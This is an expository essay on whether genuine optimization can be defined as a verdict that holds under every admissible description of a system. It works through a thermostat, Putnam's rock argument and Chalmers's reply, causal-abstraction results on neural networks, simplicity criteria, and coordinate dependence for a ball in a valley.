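# Invariance across descriptions as a criterion for genuine optimization

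## The criterion and the choices a description makes

Invariance across descriptions is a proposed test for whether a physical system really optimizes something. Optimizing here means steering towards some outcome, as a thermostat steers a room towards one temperature or a chess program steers a game towards a win. People can describe the same system in many ways, and it may appear to steer towards an outcome under some descriptions but not others. By this test, a system is an optimizer only if it appears to do so under every description in some suitable class.

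The question belongs to agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical definitions of notions such as goal, agent and optimizer. The question also draws on an older debate in the philosophy of science about what makes a fact objective. The field has no agreed definition of optimization. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, people tend to feel that they know optimization when they see it, but it has proved hard to define. Dovetail wants a definition because it expects the danger of powerful AI to come from systems that strongly optimize their surroundings.

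### One heater, several descriptions

A thermostat switches a room's electric heater on when the air falls below 19.5 °C and off when it rises above 20.5 °C. Outside it is 5 °C. If the room starts anywhere between 5 and 35 °C, after a while the air is within about half a degree of 20 °C. If someone opens a window for five minutes, the temperature drops, then comes back.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) introduced terms for such cases. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a broad set of states, the *basin of attraction*, to a small one, the *target set*, even when something disturbs it on the way. For the heater, the basin runs from 5 to 35 degrees, the target set is the band from 19.5 to 20.5, and the open window is a disturbance. The target set has to be small compared with the basin, since otherwise anything that stays put would qualify. Comparing their sizes requires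 a *measure*, a rule that assigns a size or probability to sets of states. If size means degrees, the heater's target set takes up one thirtieth of its basin.

All of this depends on one description of the room, and each choice in that description could have been different. It uses air temperature as its variable, records that temperature in fine steps, and puts the room, the heater and the thermostat inside the *boundary*, the line that separates a system from its environment.

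Suppose an observer records how much warmer the room is than the street. When it is 5 °C outside, the difference settles near 15 °C. At −5 °C it settles near 25 °C, and in changeable weather it drifts all day. The record shows no target, although the heater is doing exactly what it did before.

Or suppose a plumber cares only about burst pipes and sorts temperatures into "freezing" and "not freezing". This is a *coarse-graining*, a grouping of detailed states into fewer, broader ones. Every temperature in the basin falls into the second group, so the room starts and ends in "not freezing". The target set is now as large as the basin, so there is no optimization under this description.

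Moving the boundary gives the system a different target. If the boundary encloses only the air, and the heater counts as part of the environment, the air by itself tends to cool towards 5 °C.

Sebastian Lutz and Stephan Hartmann give a reason for caution about assuming that the first description is the right one. Their example comes from their part of Nounou, Dorato and colleagues (2010), *A new perspective on objectivity and conventionalism*, a symposium on a book about symmetry in physics. It concerns the furniture in a graduate student's office. One structure that fits the furniture contains two objects, a chair and a desk, and the relation "is lighter than". Another contains legs, surfaces and backs, with the properties of belonging to a chair or to a desk. The world does not come with either structure, so the choice between them is a convention until someone gives a further argument.

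The description also involves a choice about time. If the heated room is sealed off for long enough, its power source runs down, its materials decay, and the temperature band is no longer meaningful. Flint does not regard this as a serious problem and suggests either assuming an outside power supply or asking only what the system does up to some time *T*. Both options are reasonable, but the verdict then depends partly on which one is chosen.

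### The criterion and its price

Write V(S, d) for the verdict on system S under description d. It equals 1 if S is an optimizing system under d, and 0 if it is not. Let D be the *admissible class*, the set of descriptions across which the verdict has to hold. The criterion is then:

S is an optimizer only if V(S, d) = 1 for every d in D.

Here S is the physical process, which stays the same when d changes. For example, moving the boundary from the whole room to the air alone does not change the room.

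The criterion requires the verdict to be positive under every description in D, which is stronger than invariance. A rock might score 0 under every description, and that verdict would also be invariant. A system fails the criterion if the verdict is positive under some descriptions and negative under others, although someone could equally hold that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about whether it genuinely optimizes.

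A system could also satisfy the formula by having a different target under each description. The room with its heater converges on 20 °C, and the air by itself converges on 5 °C, so V equals 1 whether or not the boundary includes the heater. If the criterion is meant to capture a single act of steering, it must also require the targets to correspond.

The larger drawback is that the criterion must hold "for every" description in the class, so enlarging the class can remove optimizers but never add one. If D′ contains all of D and more descriptions, then whatever passes under D′ also passes under D. Lutz and Hartmann describe the same relation in physics, where the more transformations a theory admits, the fewer properties stay the same under all of them.

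If D contains only one description, the test is empty because it just repeats the result under that description. If D contains every description anyone could write down, the plumber's description already rules out the heater, and it is hard to see what would pass. The criterion therefore has content only for classes between these extremes, and somebody has to explain where such a class comes from without choosing it to protect the verdicts they already favour.

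### Softer versions

A weaker version of the criterion requires a positive verdict under most descriptions instead of all. One crude description then no longer disqualifies the heater, but the verdict depends on how descriptions are counted. Suppose D has five members and the heater passes under three, or 60 per cent. If we add five more temperature scales, including Fahrenheit and Kelvin, the heater passes under all of them and its share rises to 80 per cent, though we have learned nothing new about it. The majority version therefore needs a measure over descriptions, in addition to the measure over states that Flint's definition already needed.

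A second way is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score that must stay within fixed bounds across D. Flint already treats optimization as a matter of degree, with a system counting as more robust if it can absorb more kinds of disturbance or larger ones. The width of the bounds matters a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed scoring an outcome by how few possible outcomes are at least as good, so that the second best of eight earns −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), tried to refine this score to reflect how much better one outcome is than another. With utility measured from the worst outcome, their score uses the share of expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

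They found that the score depends on the worst outcome in the list, even when that outcome has no chance of occurring. For example, if two outcomes with utilities 1 and 0 are equally likely by default, achieving the better one scores 0 bits. Adding an impossible third outcome with utility −1000 raises that score to almost exactly 1 bit. The score stays between 0 and 1, but in this case that range runs from no optimization to the full amount Yudkowsky's measure would give.

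The most promising way to relax the criterion, at least for the heater, is to require covariance instead of invariance. A quantity is covariant when it changes from one description to another by a known rule. Velocity is a familiar example. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, an observer seated on the train measures the passenger's velocity as 1, and an observer on the platform measures it as 31. Each can work out the other's figure by adding or subtracting 30.

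Much of the heater's behaviour fits this pattern. In Fahrenheit, the usual conversion gives a target band of 67.1 to 68.9 degrees. For an observer who records the difference between room and street temperatures, the target is 20 minus the outdoor temperature. This target changes with the weather, but anyone who knows the outdoor temperature can calculate it. So this description, which made the strict criterion fail, causes no problem for the covariant one.

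The rule has to be general and fixed in advance for all systems. Otherwise, one could list a verdict for each description and call any system "covariant". Such rules work best when a change of description can be reversed. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit can be reversed, but describing 20 °C as "not freezing" cannot, because it loses the exact temperature.

All four versions (strict, majority, graded and covariant) constrain how verdicts vary across D. A much weaker test requires only that some description in D shows optimization:

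V(S, d) = 1 for at least one d in D.

This existential test reverses the trade-off, since enlarging D can now only add optimizers, and soon everything counts as one. *Defining optimization* points out that one can take any course of events and claim that the system was optimizing for that exact outcome. Dovetail does not think this seriously threatens the notion of optimization, but does require a good definition to deal with it. A defender of the existential test would do so by admitting only good descriptions, such as those that are simple or useful for prediction. That may work, but the test would then depend on what counts as "good", just as the strict criterion depends on what counts as "admissible".

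### Why invariance has seemed a mark of objectivity

The criterion's appeal comes from physics. According to an old idea, what is objective should not depend on where one looks from, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* traces how physicists and philosophers made this idea precise. The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote in 1952 that "objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms". An automorphism is a one-to-one mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves all its basic relations.

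Weyl had worked through the idea in a lecture of about 1948, which Scholz (2015) reconstructs in *Weyl's search for a difference between 'physical' and 'mathematical' automorphisms*. The lecture illustrates the problem of choosing D. In Euclidean geometry as a mathematician understands it, the automorphisms include enlargements, so a triangle's shape is objective but its size is not. For classical physics Weyl used a smaller group that excludes enlargements, so size is also invariant and therefore objective. On Weyl's account, mathematicians may choose their group quite freely, but a physicist has to "question Nature to reveal him her true group of automorphisms". Nobody has yet formulated the corresponding question for optimizers in a way that could be tested empirically.

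Robert Nozick built a general theory around invariance in *Invariances* (2001). He described an objective fact as one that is "invariant under all admissible transformations", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of the book. Nozick thought this explained why objective facts are accessible from different angles, why people can agree about them, and why they do not depend on anyone's beliefs or wishes. In his temperature example, whatever changes between the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales is not an objective fact about how hot a thing is.

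Colin McGinn accepted that example and little else when he reviewed Nozick's book in The New York Review of Books (2002). In relativity theory, observers in relative motion measure different distances and durations but agree on a certain combination of the two, which Nozick took to be more objective. McGinn replied that distances and durations are still public and mind-independent, so their dependence on a frame doesn't make them less objective. The objection seems right, and it favours covariance over the strict criterion. If velocity can be fully real while its value varies by rule from one observer to another, perhaps optimization can too.

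Lutz and Hartmann make a different point, which counts against invariance as a necessary condition. A structure may represent the world correctly but incompletely, and an objective property that is missing from it may then fail to be invariant. The plumber's description is likewise accurate but incomplete. It omits the temperature differences to which the thermostat responds, so the absence of a target in that description is poor evidence that the heater has none.

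Philosophers of science have another test for what is real, which is easily confused with invariance across descriptions. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust when several independent means of detection agree on it. People trust that a table is there because they see and feel its edges in the same place. The reasoning is statistical. If three independent methods each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

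That calculation holds only if the findings are independent, and redescription does not make them independent. If the temperature settles in Celsius, it follows by arithmetic that it settles in Fahrenheit, so the second finding adds no evidence. Independent evidence about the heater would come from a thermometer, an electricity meter that runs faster on cold nights, and visitors who take their coats off whatever the weather. Wimsatt warns of illusory robustness, in which methods agree because they share a hidden source of error. Harris (2025) makes clear in *Robustness Reexamined* that the sort of independence the argument requires is still in dispute.

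Robustness is also more lenient. Wimsatt's procedure includes finding out how far an invariance extends and explaining where it breaks down, so a single failure leads to further inquiry instead of ending it, as it would under the strict criterion.

### Who has proposed it for optimizers

Partial versions of the criterion exist, but nobody appears to have published it in the general form given above, with an explicit class of descriptions that covers variables, detail and boundary together.

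The clearest invariance criterion comes from MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents, so they call any measure of optimization that changes under those operations "very questionable". Their criterion uses a small, well-motivated set of descriptions D, which differ only in the numbers assigned to outcomes. It leaves open which outcomes to include and where to draw the agent's boundary.

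Flint declines to divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on, so whether the system counts as optimizing cannot depend on where that division falls. For a computer running an optimization program, he insists on describing the configuration by its atoms, even though the program's variables would be more convenient. In the terms used here, that comes close to choosing a single description and defending it on physical grounds.

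One side of a recent dispute about agency assumes the criterion without stating it. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent is relative to arbitrary commitments. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies in a footnote that, on this view, agency would belong to a perspective and could no longer be an objective feature of a system. The reply holds only if objective features must be the same in every frame, which McGinn denied for distance and duration. The footnote does not specify which frames should count.

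## A rock under unrestricted descriptions

If every description counts, a rock can be described as almost anything. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can influence, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a very simple abstract computer, defined by a list of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam was attacking the view that having a mind means running the right program, because a rock that runs every program would then have a mind too.

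### Reading a program off a rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof before replying to it. It goes as follows.

1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Its complete physical state, down to the last particle, is never the same twice. Putnam's reason is that radiation from some natural clock always reaches it.
2. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of complete states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Because no state recurs, no two of these sets overlap.
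3. Choose an automaton. Putnam chose one that alternates between states A and B, so over seven steps it goes ABABABA.
4. Group the rock's states to match. Say that the rock is in *a* whenever its complete state lies in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in *b* whenever it lies in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
5. Read *a* as A and *b* as B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton's rules require.

A different automaton needs only a different grouping of physical states. Chalmers points out that the groups stay fixed once they are defined, although they may look as if they change from minute to minute. Putnam uses the time only to pick out which states belong to each group.

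Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, gives a minimal version of the argument, in which a system implements an automaton if it has enough distinguishable states to match the automaton's, whatever those states are like and however the system's parts interact. Curtis-Trudel also explains what we would lose by accepting the conclusion. Suppose someone wants to predict a robot's path through an obstacle course. If the robot implements every route-finding program at once, learning that it implements a particular one doesn't help predict where it will turn. After the robot has finished, some program will always fit the path it took.

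### A target for the rock

The same steps can give the rock a target. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the sets of states that a system passes through, with no overlaps, and let g(1), …, g(n) be any list of numbers at all. Define a description f by

f(s) = g(i) for every state s in sᵢ.

The sets don't overlap, so f never assigns two numbers to one state. Nothing else limits the choice of g. The table applies this to a rock and to a robot that drives to its charger.

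| Minute | Rock, relabelled as a "temperature" (°C) | Robot's distance from its charger (m) | Robot, relabelled as a "distance" (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 28 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 22 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 4 |

Under these descriptions the rock settles at 20 and the robot wanders. If D contains every description, the robot therefore fails the strict criterion, and everything else fails it by the same construction. The rock passes the existential test. Covariance doesn't help either if the table itself may serve as the conversion rule.

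But the table covers only one run, and an optimizing system in Flint's sense has to reach its target from many starting points and after disturbances. The table doesn't determine what the rock's "temperature" would have been if the rock had started differently, or if someone had kicked it at 12:03. Chalmers's reply to Putnam starts from the same omission.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers requires the link between states to be lawful. If a system implements a rule that takes A to B, whenever it is in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it must go on to one that counts as B. He calls this a *strong conditional*. The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, a slightly different gust of wind at 12:01 might have sent it into a state outside all the groups. Second, if the automaton has further states, C and D, that this run never reaches, nothing in the rock corresponds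 to the rule that takes C to D. Putnam has matched only one trace of the automaton, the sequence of states from a single run, and left out everything it would have done on other runs.

Putnam tried to show that the rock's being in *a* determined its move to *b*, but his argument also assumed knowledge of the outside influences during the following minute. Chalmers rejects this assumption because fixing everything that will act on the rock in the next minute comes close to fixing the answer. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) gives up Putnam's full conclusion and defends the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run.

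The requirement of strong conditionals is weaker than it looks. Chalmers proves that any system with a *clock* and a *dial* implements every automaton that takes no input, even under this requirement. A clock is a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. In a rock, radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a mark on the surface as the dial. The dial position selects a starting state, and the clock carries the system through the states that follow.

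The construction carries over to convergence. Give each dial position j a starting "temperature" xⱼ between 5 and 35, and after i ticks of the clock label the rock

x(i, j) = 20 + (xⱼ − 20)/2ⁱ.

The label's distance from 20 halves at each tick. The distance starts at 15 or less, so after five ticks it is at most 15/32, or about 0.47, and the label is within the heated room's target band. If someone turns the dial halfway through, the label jumps and then continues toward 20. If someone resets the clock, the label returns to its starting value and approaches 20 again. Under this description, the rock has a basin, a target set and a recovery from disturbance.

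Its weak point is the size of the target set, because the verdict on this rock depends on how that size is measured. Measured in degrees, the target set is one thirtieth of the basin, as it was for the heater. But suppose the clock has 1,001 states, numbered from 0 to 1,000. The target set contains the 996 states from tick 5 onwards, so if each clock state counts equally, it fills nearly the whole basin and there is almost no optimization.

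The choice of description can just as reliably remove the robot's target. Suppose the robot has an internal clock that keeps running at the charger, and we describe the robot's state only by whether the number of ticks is odd or even. That state alternates for as long as the clock runs and never settles, regardless of where the robot starts or whether someone pushes it.

### Inputs and parts

One might reply that a real disturbance must have a real effect. Opening a window cools the heated room, but the rock's clock keeps ticking regardless. Putnam accepted that inputs and outputs constrain the mapping more than internal states do, so he limited his claim to systems that have the right outputs for their inputs. Such a system, he argued, implements any automaton with that pattern of behaviour.

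Chalmers finds that the strong conditionals also rule this out, unless the system has an *input memory*, a part that ends up in a different state for every possible history of inputs. A rock that gained a scratch each time someone opened the window would have one. If we label each pattern of scratches with the temperature that a heated room would have after the same history, the rock "recovers" from every open window. Chalmers's own example is a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives. With a dial and an input memory, it also implements an automaton that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero in either case. He calls this result counterintuitive but sees no way around it for automata of this kind.

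His remedy is the *combinatorial-state automaton*, in which a state is a list of components and the rules fix how each component's next value depends on the others. A physical system implements one only if a separate region of the system corresponds to each component and the rules hold for every combination of values. The heated room might do this with its thermostat, heater and air. If someone put the thermostat in a different state, the heater would respond as the rules require. The scratches don't implement the same automaton because they have no separate region for the thermostat.

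Faking these separate parts is possible in principle but would take an enormous amount of matter. Each component would have to store the whole previous state, so a system with three components would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times its original size. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system qualifies this way. He would still like to exclude systems that are only logically possible, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he does not settle on the wording.

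He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, since computers with virtual memory move the same value from one physical location to another and still compute. Sprevak (2012) goes further in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, arguing that the account is not general enough, leaves key relations unclear and does not block the triviality arguments. According to Curtis-Trudel, few philosophers now accept that computation is trivial, but philosophers disagree about why it isn't. The proposed restrictions he lists include causal, counterfactual, representational and pragmatic ones, along with Peter Godfrey-Smith's appeal to naturalness, and none is clearly favored.

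Applied to optimizers, Chalmers's reply rules out Putnam's original rock, and any sensible D should include his requirement of strong conditionals. Flint's definition already comes close to requiring them. But the clock, the dial and the scratches show that this requirement isn't enough.

### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers who study how neural networks work face a similar difficulty, and they can test it experimentally. Many use *causal abstraction*, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. They match the interventions using an *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates the network's internal activity into new variables. This map is part of the description, as this report uses the term.

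Suppose a network must decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the left pair and the right pair, then compares the answers. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher runs it on two different inputs and translates its internal activity with the alignment map. The researcher then copies the value of the variable that should hold the left pair's answer from one run into the other, translates back and lets the network finish. The test succeeds if the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of tests that succeed.

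Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be as complicated as one likes, some map makes the match perfect for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Each layer of the network keeps its inputs distinct, so no information about them disappears.
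- At each layer, every possible output has some internal activity that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to line up with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm for the task the network already performs, which resembles Putnam's limited claim about systems with the right inputs and outputs. The second and third assumptions are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues argue that they hold approximately in practice but acknowledge settings in which at least one fails.

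The experiments go beyond the theorem, since they include networks that can't do the task. With the most complex maps, a small network with random weights scored over 80 per cent on the matching-pairs task. The team also tested the Pythia language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align them with the algorithm. They could also align untrained models of every size with it perfectly.

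These results bear on Chalmers's remedy because causal abstraction also tests what a network would do under intervention. Its interventions cover only values that some input could produce, so it is somewhat less demanding than his strong conditionals. It also doesn't require separate regions, as he does, so an alignment map can mix all the neurons in a layer and put its variables anywhere. The simplest map in the study, which leaves the neurons as they are and assigns separate ones to each variable, is close to what Chalmers asked for, and it generally gave the worst scores.

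Two findings limit the problem. On the matching-pairs task, an algorithm that only copies the first object into memory stayed at around 50 per cent even with complex maps, though the researchers suspect that their maps were too small. More importantly, the alignment failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on new ones.

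### Where could the class come from?

The rock and the networks make some restriction on D unavoidable, and this gives rise to an argument that the invariance criterion is circular:

1. With no restriction on D, the criterion rejects every system.
2. So D must contain only natural descriptions, in some sense of "natural".
3. If "natural" means "shows the real optimizers", the criterion assumes its answer.
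4. If it means "useful to us", the verdict depends on us.
5. If it is a primitive notion that nobody can define further, it needs support from somewhere else.
6. So the criterion cannot, on its own, tell us which systems really optimize.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Someone who drops the odd-and-even description because it hides the robot's target has already decided that the robot has a target, so applying the criterion only repeats that decision.

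Some people would happily accept the position in premise 4. Curtis-Trudel defends a version of it for computation, using an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. One person may count 52 cards in a pile where another counts one pack. Both are right, but counting is still not trivial, because the question of how many cards there are has only one correct answer. Similarly, a circuit that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1, and OR if it stands for 0. Engineers have good reasons to fix one reading, and whether the circuit works is then an empirical matter.

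This is a good defence of talking about optimizers, but it gives up the invariance criterion, which was meant to find optimizers whatever anyone's purposes are. Sprevak identifies a further problem in the case of computation. If cognitive science explains minds by the computations that brains implement, and implementation depends on our beliefs and interests, then minds are being explained in terms of minds. Optimization has a parallel problem, because people with purposes are among the systems that the criterion should classify. A description that predicts well whatever the observer wants would depend on us much less.

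The best-known argument for a primitive notion comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In a 1983 paper, *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, he observed that any collection of things, however miscellaneous, shares some property, if only that of belonging to the collection. Only a small minority of properties, such as mass and charge, are *natural*. These make things genuinely alike and appear in the laws of nature. Lewis was willing to take naturalness as primitive because of how much it contributes to accounts of similarity, laws and meaning. None of these topics has anything to do with optimizers, so his argument provides the kind of separate support that premise 5 requires.

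*Computational Implementation* (2016) takes a similar approach to computers. It treats physical realization as primitive, on the grounds that concepts such as cause, person and knowledge have also resisted definition in other terms. This is reasonable, but Chalmers doubted that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could answer Putnam's argument. Lewis's perfectly natural properties also belong to fundamental physics, so they don't include room temperature or distance from a charger. Lewis allowed for degrees of naturalness, with a property counting as less natural the longer its definition in perfectly natural terms. Someone would still have to decide how long a definition can be before a description is excluded from D.

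The argument's weak point is that premises 3 to 5 don't cover every option. "Natural" could stand for a property that can be defined without mentioning optimizers or human interests. A description might qualify because its present state is enough to predict its next state, because someone could intervene on its variables separately, because each variable belongs to a limited region of space, or because it is simple. None of these properties is circular in the sense of premise 3, but each needs a reason why it, rather than another, should decide what counts as an optimizer.

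### When using examples is legitimate

Part of that reason will probably come from examples. Most people would change a definition that made the rock an optimizer and the heater a non-optimizer. Philosophers and scientists often adjust rules in the light of cases, even though doing so here might seem to bring the circularity back. In 1955, Nelson Goodman described how people give up a rule if it has consequences they can't accept, and give up a judgement about a case if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls later called the result reflective equilibrium.

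The practice becomes viciously circular when the rule can never overturn a judgement. If someone admits or drops descriptions one at a time to protect each verdict, D just lists their prior opinions. A rule drawn up for the heater and the rock has content beyond those examples if it also gives definite answers about bacteria, markets and falling water, including some unwelcome ones. The experiment with new names applied the same test to alignment maps, which matched the algorithm on familiar names but failed on new ones.

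Chalmers's paper is a fair example of adjusting definitions and judgements to each other. He starts from the judgement that a rock doesn't implement every automaton and changes his definition of implementation several times to fit it. The final version also excludes computers with virtual memory, which he would prefer to include, so his definition isn't just a restatement of his opinions.

### Restricting by simplicity

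Putnam's groupings are strange partly because they take so long to write out. Defining s₁ for an ordinary rock requires specifying a large set of particle configurations, while "the temperature of the air" takes a few words. Millhouse (2019) formalizes this in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*. An interpretation has to map a system's physical states to an abstract machine's states, and the machine's inputs to interventions on the system, so that what would happen in one matches what would happen in the other. Among interpretations that do this, Millhouse prefers simpler ones, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

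The Kolmogorov complexity of a message is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of a string of a million 1s. This string is about as complex as the number 1,000,000, because a program needs little more than that number to print it. A million random digits would usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves.

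Requiring simple descriptions works well against Putnam's rock but less well against a rock that has a clock and a dial, because the formula that makes its label approach 20 fits on one line. It also doesn't protect the robot from the strict criterion, since "odd or even" is shorter than any account of where the robot is. A rule that always preferred the shortest description would put every state into a single group. Simplicity therefore has to be balanced against some measure of how much a description captures, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to do this for alignment maps. They did find that simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. This suggests that how complex a map must be to produce a match is informative about the network, even when the existence of a match is not.

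There is also a technical problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language that runs it. Write K_U(d) for the complexity of description d on machine U, and K_V(d) for its complexity on machine V. A standard theorem states that for every d,

|K_U(d) − K_V(d)| ≤ c,

where the constant c depends on the two machines but not on d. It is roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. For very long messages people usually ignore it.

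It can decide the verdict for a system as small as the heated room. Suppose D admits descriptions of up to 50 bits. On machine U, the temperature description takes 40 bits and a rival, under which the heater has no target, takes 60. Only the temperature description is in D, so the heater passes. Machine V has the rival as one of its basic instructions, so the rival takes only 5 bits, while the temperature description takes 70. Only the rival is in D, so the heater fails. Both sets of figures are consistent with the theorem if c = 60.

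This reversal can't happen when two descriptions differ in length by more than 2c, because each length can shift by at most c. The groupings for Putnam's rock are enormously longer than their rivals, but that doesn't guarantee a difference of more than 2c. Someone can design a machine with any given grouping built in, however long, and for that machine c is about as long as the grouping itself. Lewis noticed the same problem with measuring the simplicity of theories. Anyone can define a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where a complicated theory is true, and then state the theory as "everything is F". He responded by allowing only predicates for natural properties.

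Bennett (2024) warns in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that simplicity is a property of form and generalization a property of function, so any correlation between them depends on interpretation. This is an objection to choosing the machine on which short descriptions make the best predictions. A more modest policy is to agree on a few ordinary machines and accept a comparison only if the difference exceeds 2c for every pair of them. This excludes Putnam's original rock, but it will often leave the question undecided for anything as small as a thermostat.

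## A ball in a valley under changes of coordinates and measure

A ball's distance from the bottom of a valley and the logarithm of that distance are both ordinary quantities that take only a few words to define, but they give different measures of how strongly the ball optimizes. This disagreement is harder to dismiss than Putnam's groupings, which nobody would normally use to describe a rock.

### The ball and the program

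*The ground of optimization* counts a ball in a small valley as an optimizing system. The basin contains every position in the valley, and the target set is the bottom. If someone nudges the ball or changes its speed on the way down, it still ends up there. Flint calls this weak optimization because the ball reaches the bottom despite only a few kinds of disturbance. A robot tasked with moving the ball to the bottom could also lift it over a barrier. But the robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since flipping one bit in its memory might disable it or reverse its goal.

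Flint's other main example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It stores an estimate x and repeatedly moves it downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. Each step is

x_new = x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

From a first guess of 1, the first step gives 1.004. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps start correcting it. The program stops when the slope, 4x(x² − 2), is within 10⁻⁸ of zero.

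Flint is wrong that the first guess can be any number whatsoever. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, a guess of 0 stays at 0, and from 30 the estimates grow without limit. Guesses between about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ and 15.87 do lead to √2. The program stops within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of √2, so the target takes up roughly one part in 13 billion of that basin's length.

### What relabelling leaves alone

Let h be a one-to-one relabelling of a system's states, so that each state gets a new label and no two states share one. If T is the target set, h(T) contains the new labels of the same states. A trajectory that is in T from some moment onwards is, after relabelling, in h(T) from the same moment onwards. So under any one-to-one relabelling, trajectories still enter the target set and stay there, and the basin still contains states outside the target.

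This settles, under every relabelling, two of the systems that Flint says are not optimizing. If someone pushes a satellite, it moves to a new orbit and doesn't return to the old one, at least when there is no drag, so trajectories that start outside the old orbit never enter it. Daniel Filan had offered the second system, a bottle cap, as a problem for definitions of optimization because it keeps water in a small region. Water inside the bottle stays there, but water outside doesn't come in, so the basin is no bigger than the target.

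Flint's verdict that the universe is not an optimizing system is less secure. The universe tends towards maximum disorder, and he excludes it only because disordered arrangements make up nearly all the possible ones, so the target fills almost the whole basin. That argument gives every arrangement equal weight. Entropy, the standard measure of disorder, grows with the logarithm of the number of arrangements. If we give equal weight to equal ranges of entropy instead, the most disordered states take up only a small part of the basin, and the universe counts as an optimizing system.

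Flint's verdict on a billiard table depends on which variables make up a state. He says that a table of moving balls is not an optimizing system, because shifting a ball changes where they all come to rest. That reasoning works if a state includes only positions. If a state also includes velocities, which Flint allows people to disturb in the valley example, then the table reaches the target "every ball at rest" from any start.

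The part of the definition that survives relabelling is too lenient alone, since it admits any system that permanently leaves even one state. The definition therefore also depends on the target being "small". When there are finitely many states and each counts once, relabelling can't change the target's share of them, but counting doesn't give a useful share for continuous quantities. The formula u = x/(1 + x) pairs each positive number with a number between 0 and 1, so an interval has as many points as the whole positive line. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* raises the related difficulty that a square-root algorithm may converge to a neighbourhood with as many points as its basin, although it seems to have done some optimizing. Using length instead avoids this, but then every finite interval is a zero share of an infinite line, whether it is a millimetre or a kilometre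 long.

Whether a perturbation is "slight" also depends on the choice of *metric*, a rule that assigns distances between states. A review published with *The ground of optimization* calls the clause about perturbations redundant, because a push that leaves the system in its basin merely gives it a new starting point. That is correct if the push doesn't alter the valley, but it leaves open how large a push the ball can absorb, and measuring that requires a metric. A one-centimetre push might take the ball from 50 to 51 cm or from 1 to 2 cm. In log₁₀ of the distance, the first push is a change of 0.009 and the second 0.3.

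### How small is the target?

Let x be the ball's distance from the bottom in metres, ranging from 0.0001 (a tenth of a millimetre) to 1. The ball counts as having arrived when x is at most 0.01 (one centimetre). The table shows this target's score, measured by length, in three coordinates. A target that fills half the range scores 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit.

| Coordinate | Whole range | Target | Target's share | Bits |
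|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, x | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 1/101 | 6.7 |
| Square of the distance, x² | 10⁻⁸ to 1 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ | 1/10,001 | 13.3 |
| Logarithm, log₁₀ x | −4 to 0 | −4 to −2 | 1/2 | 1 |

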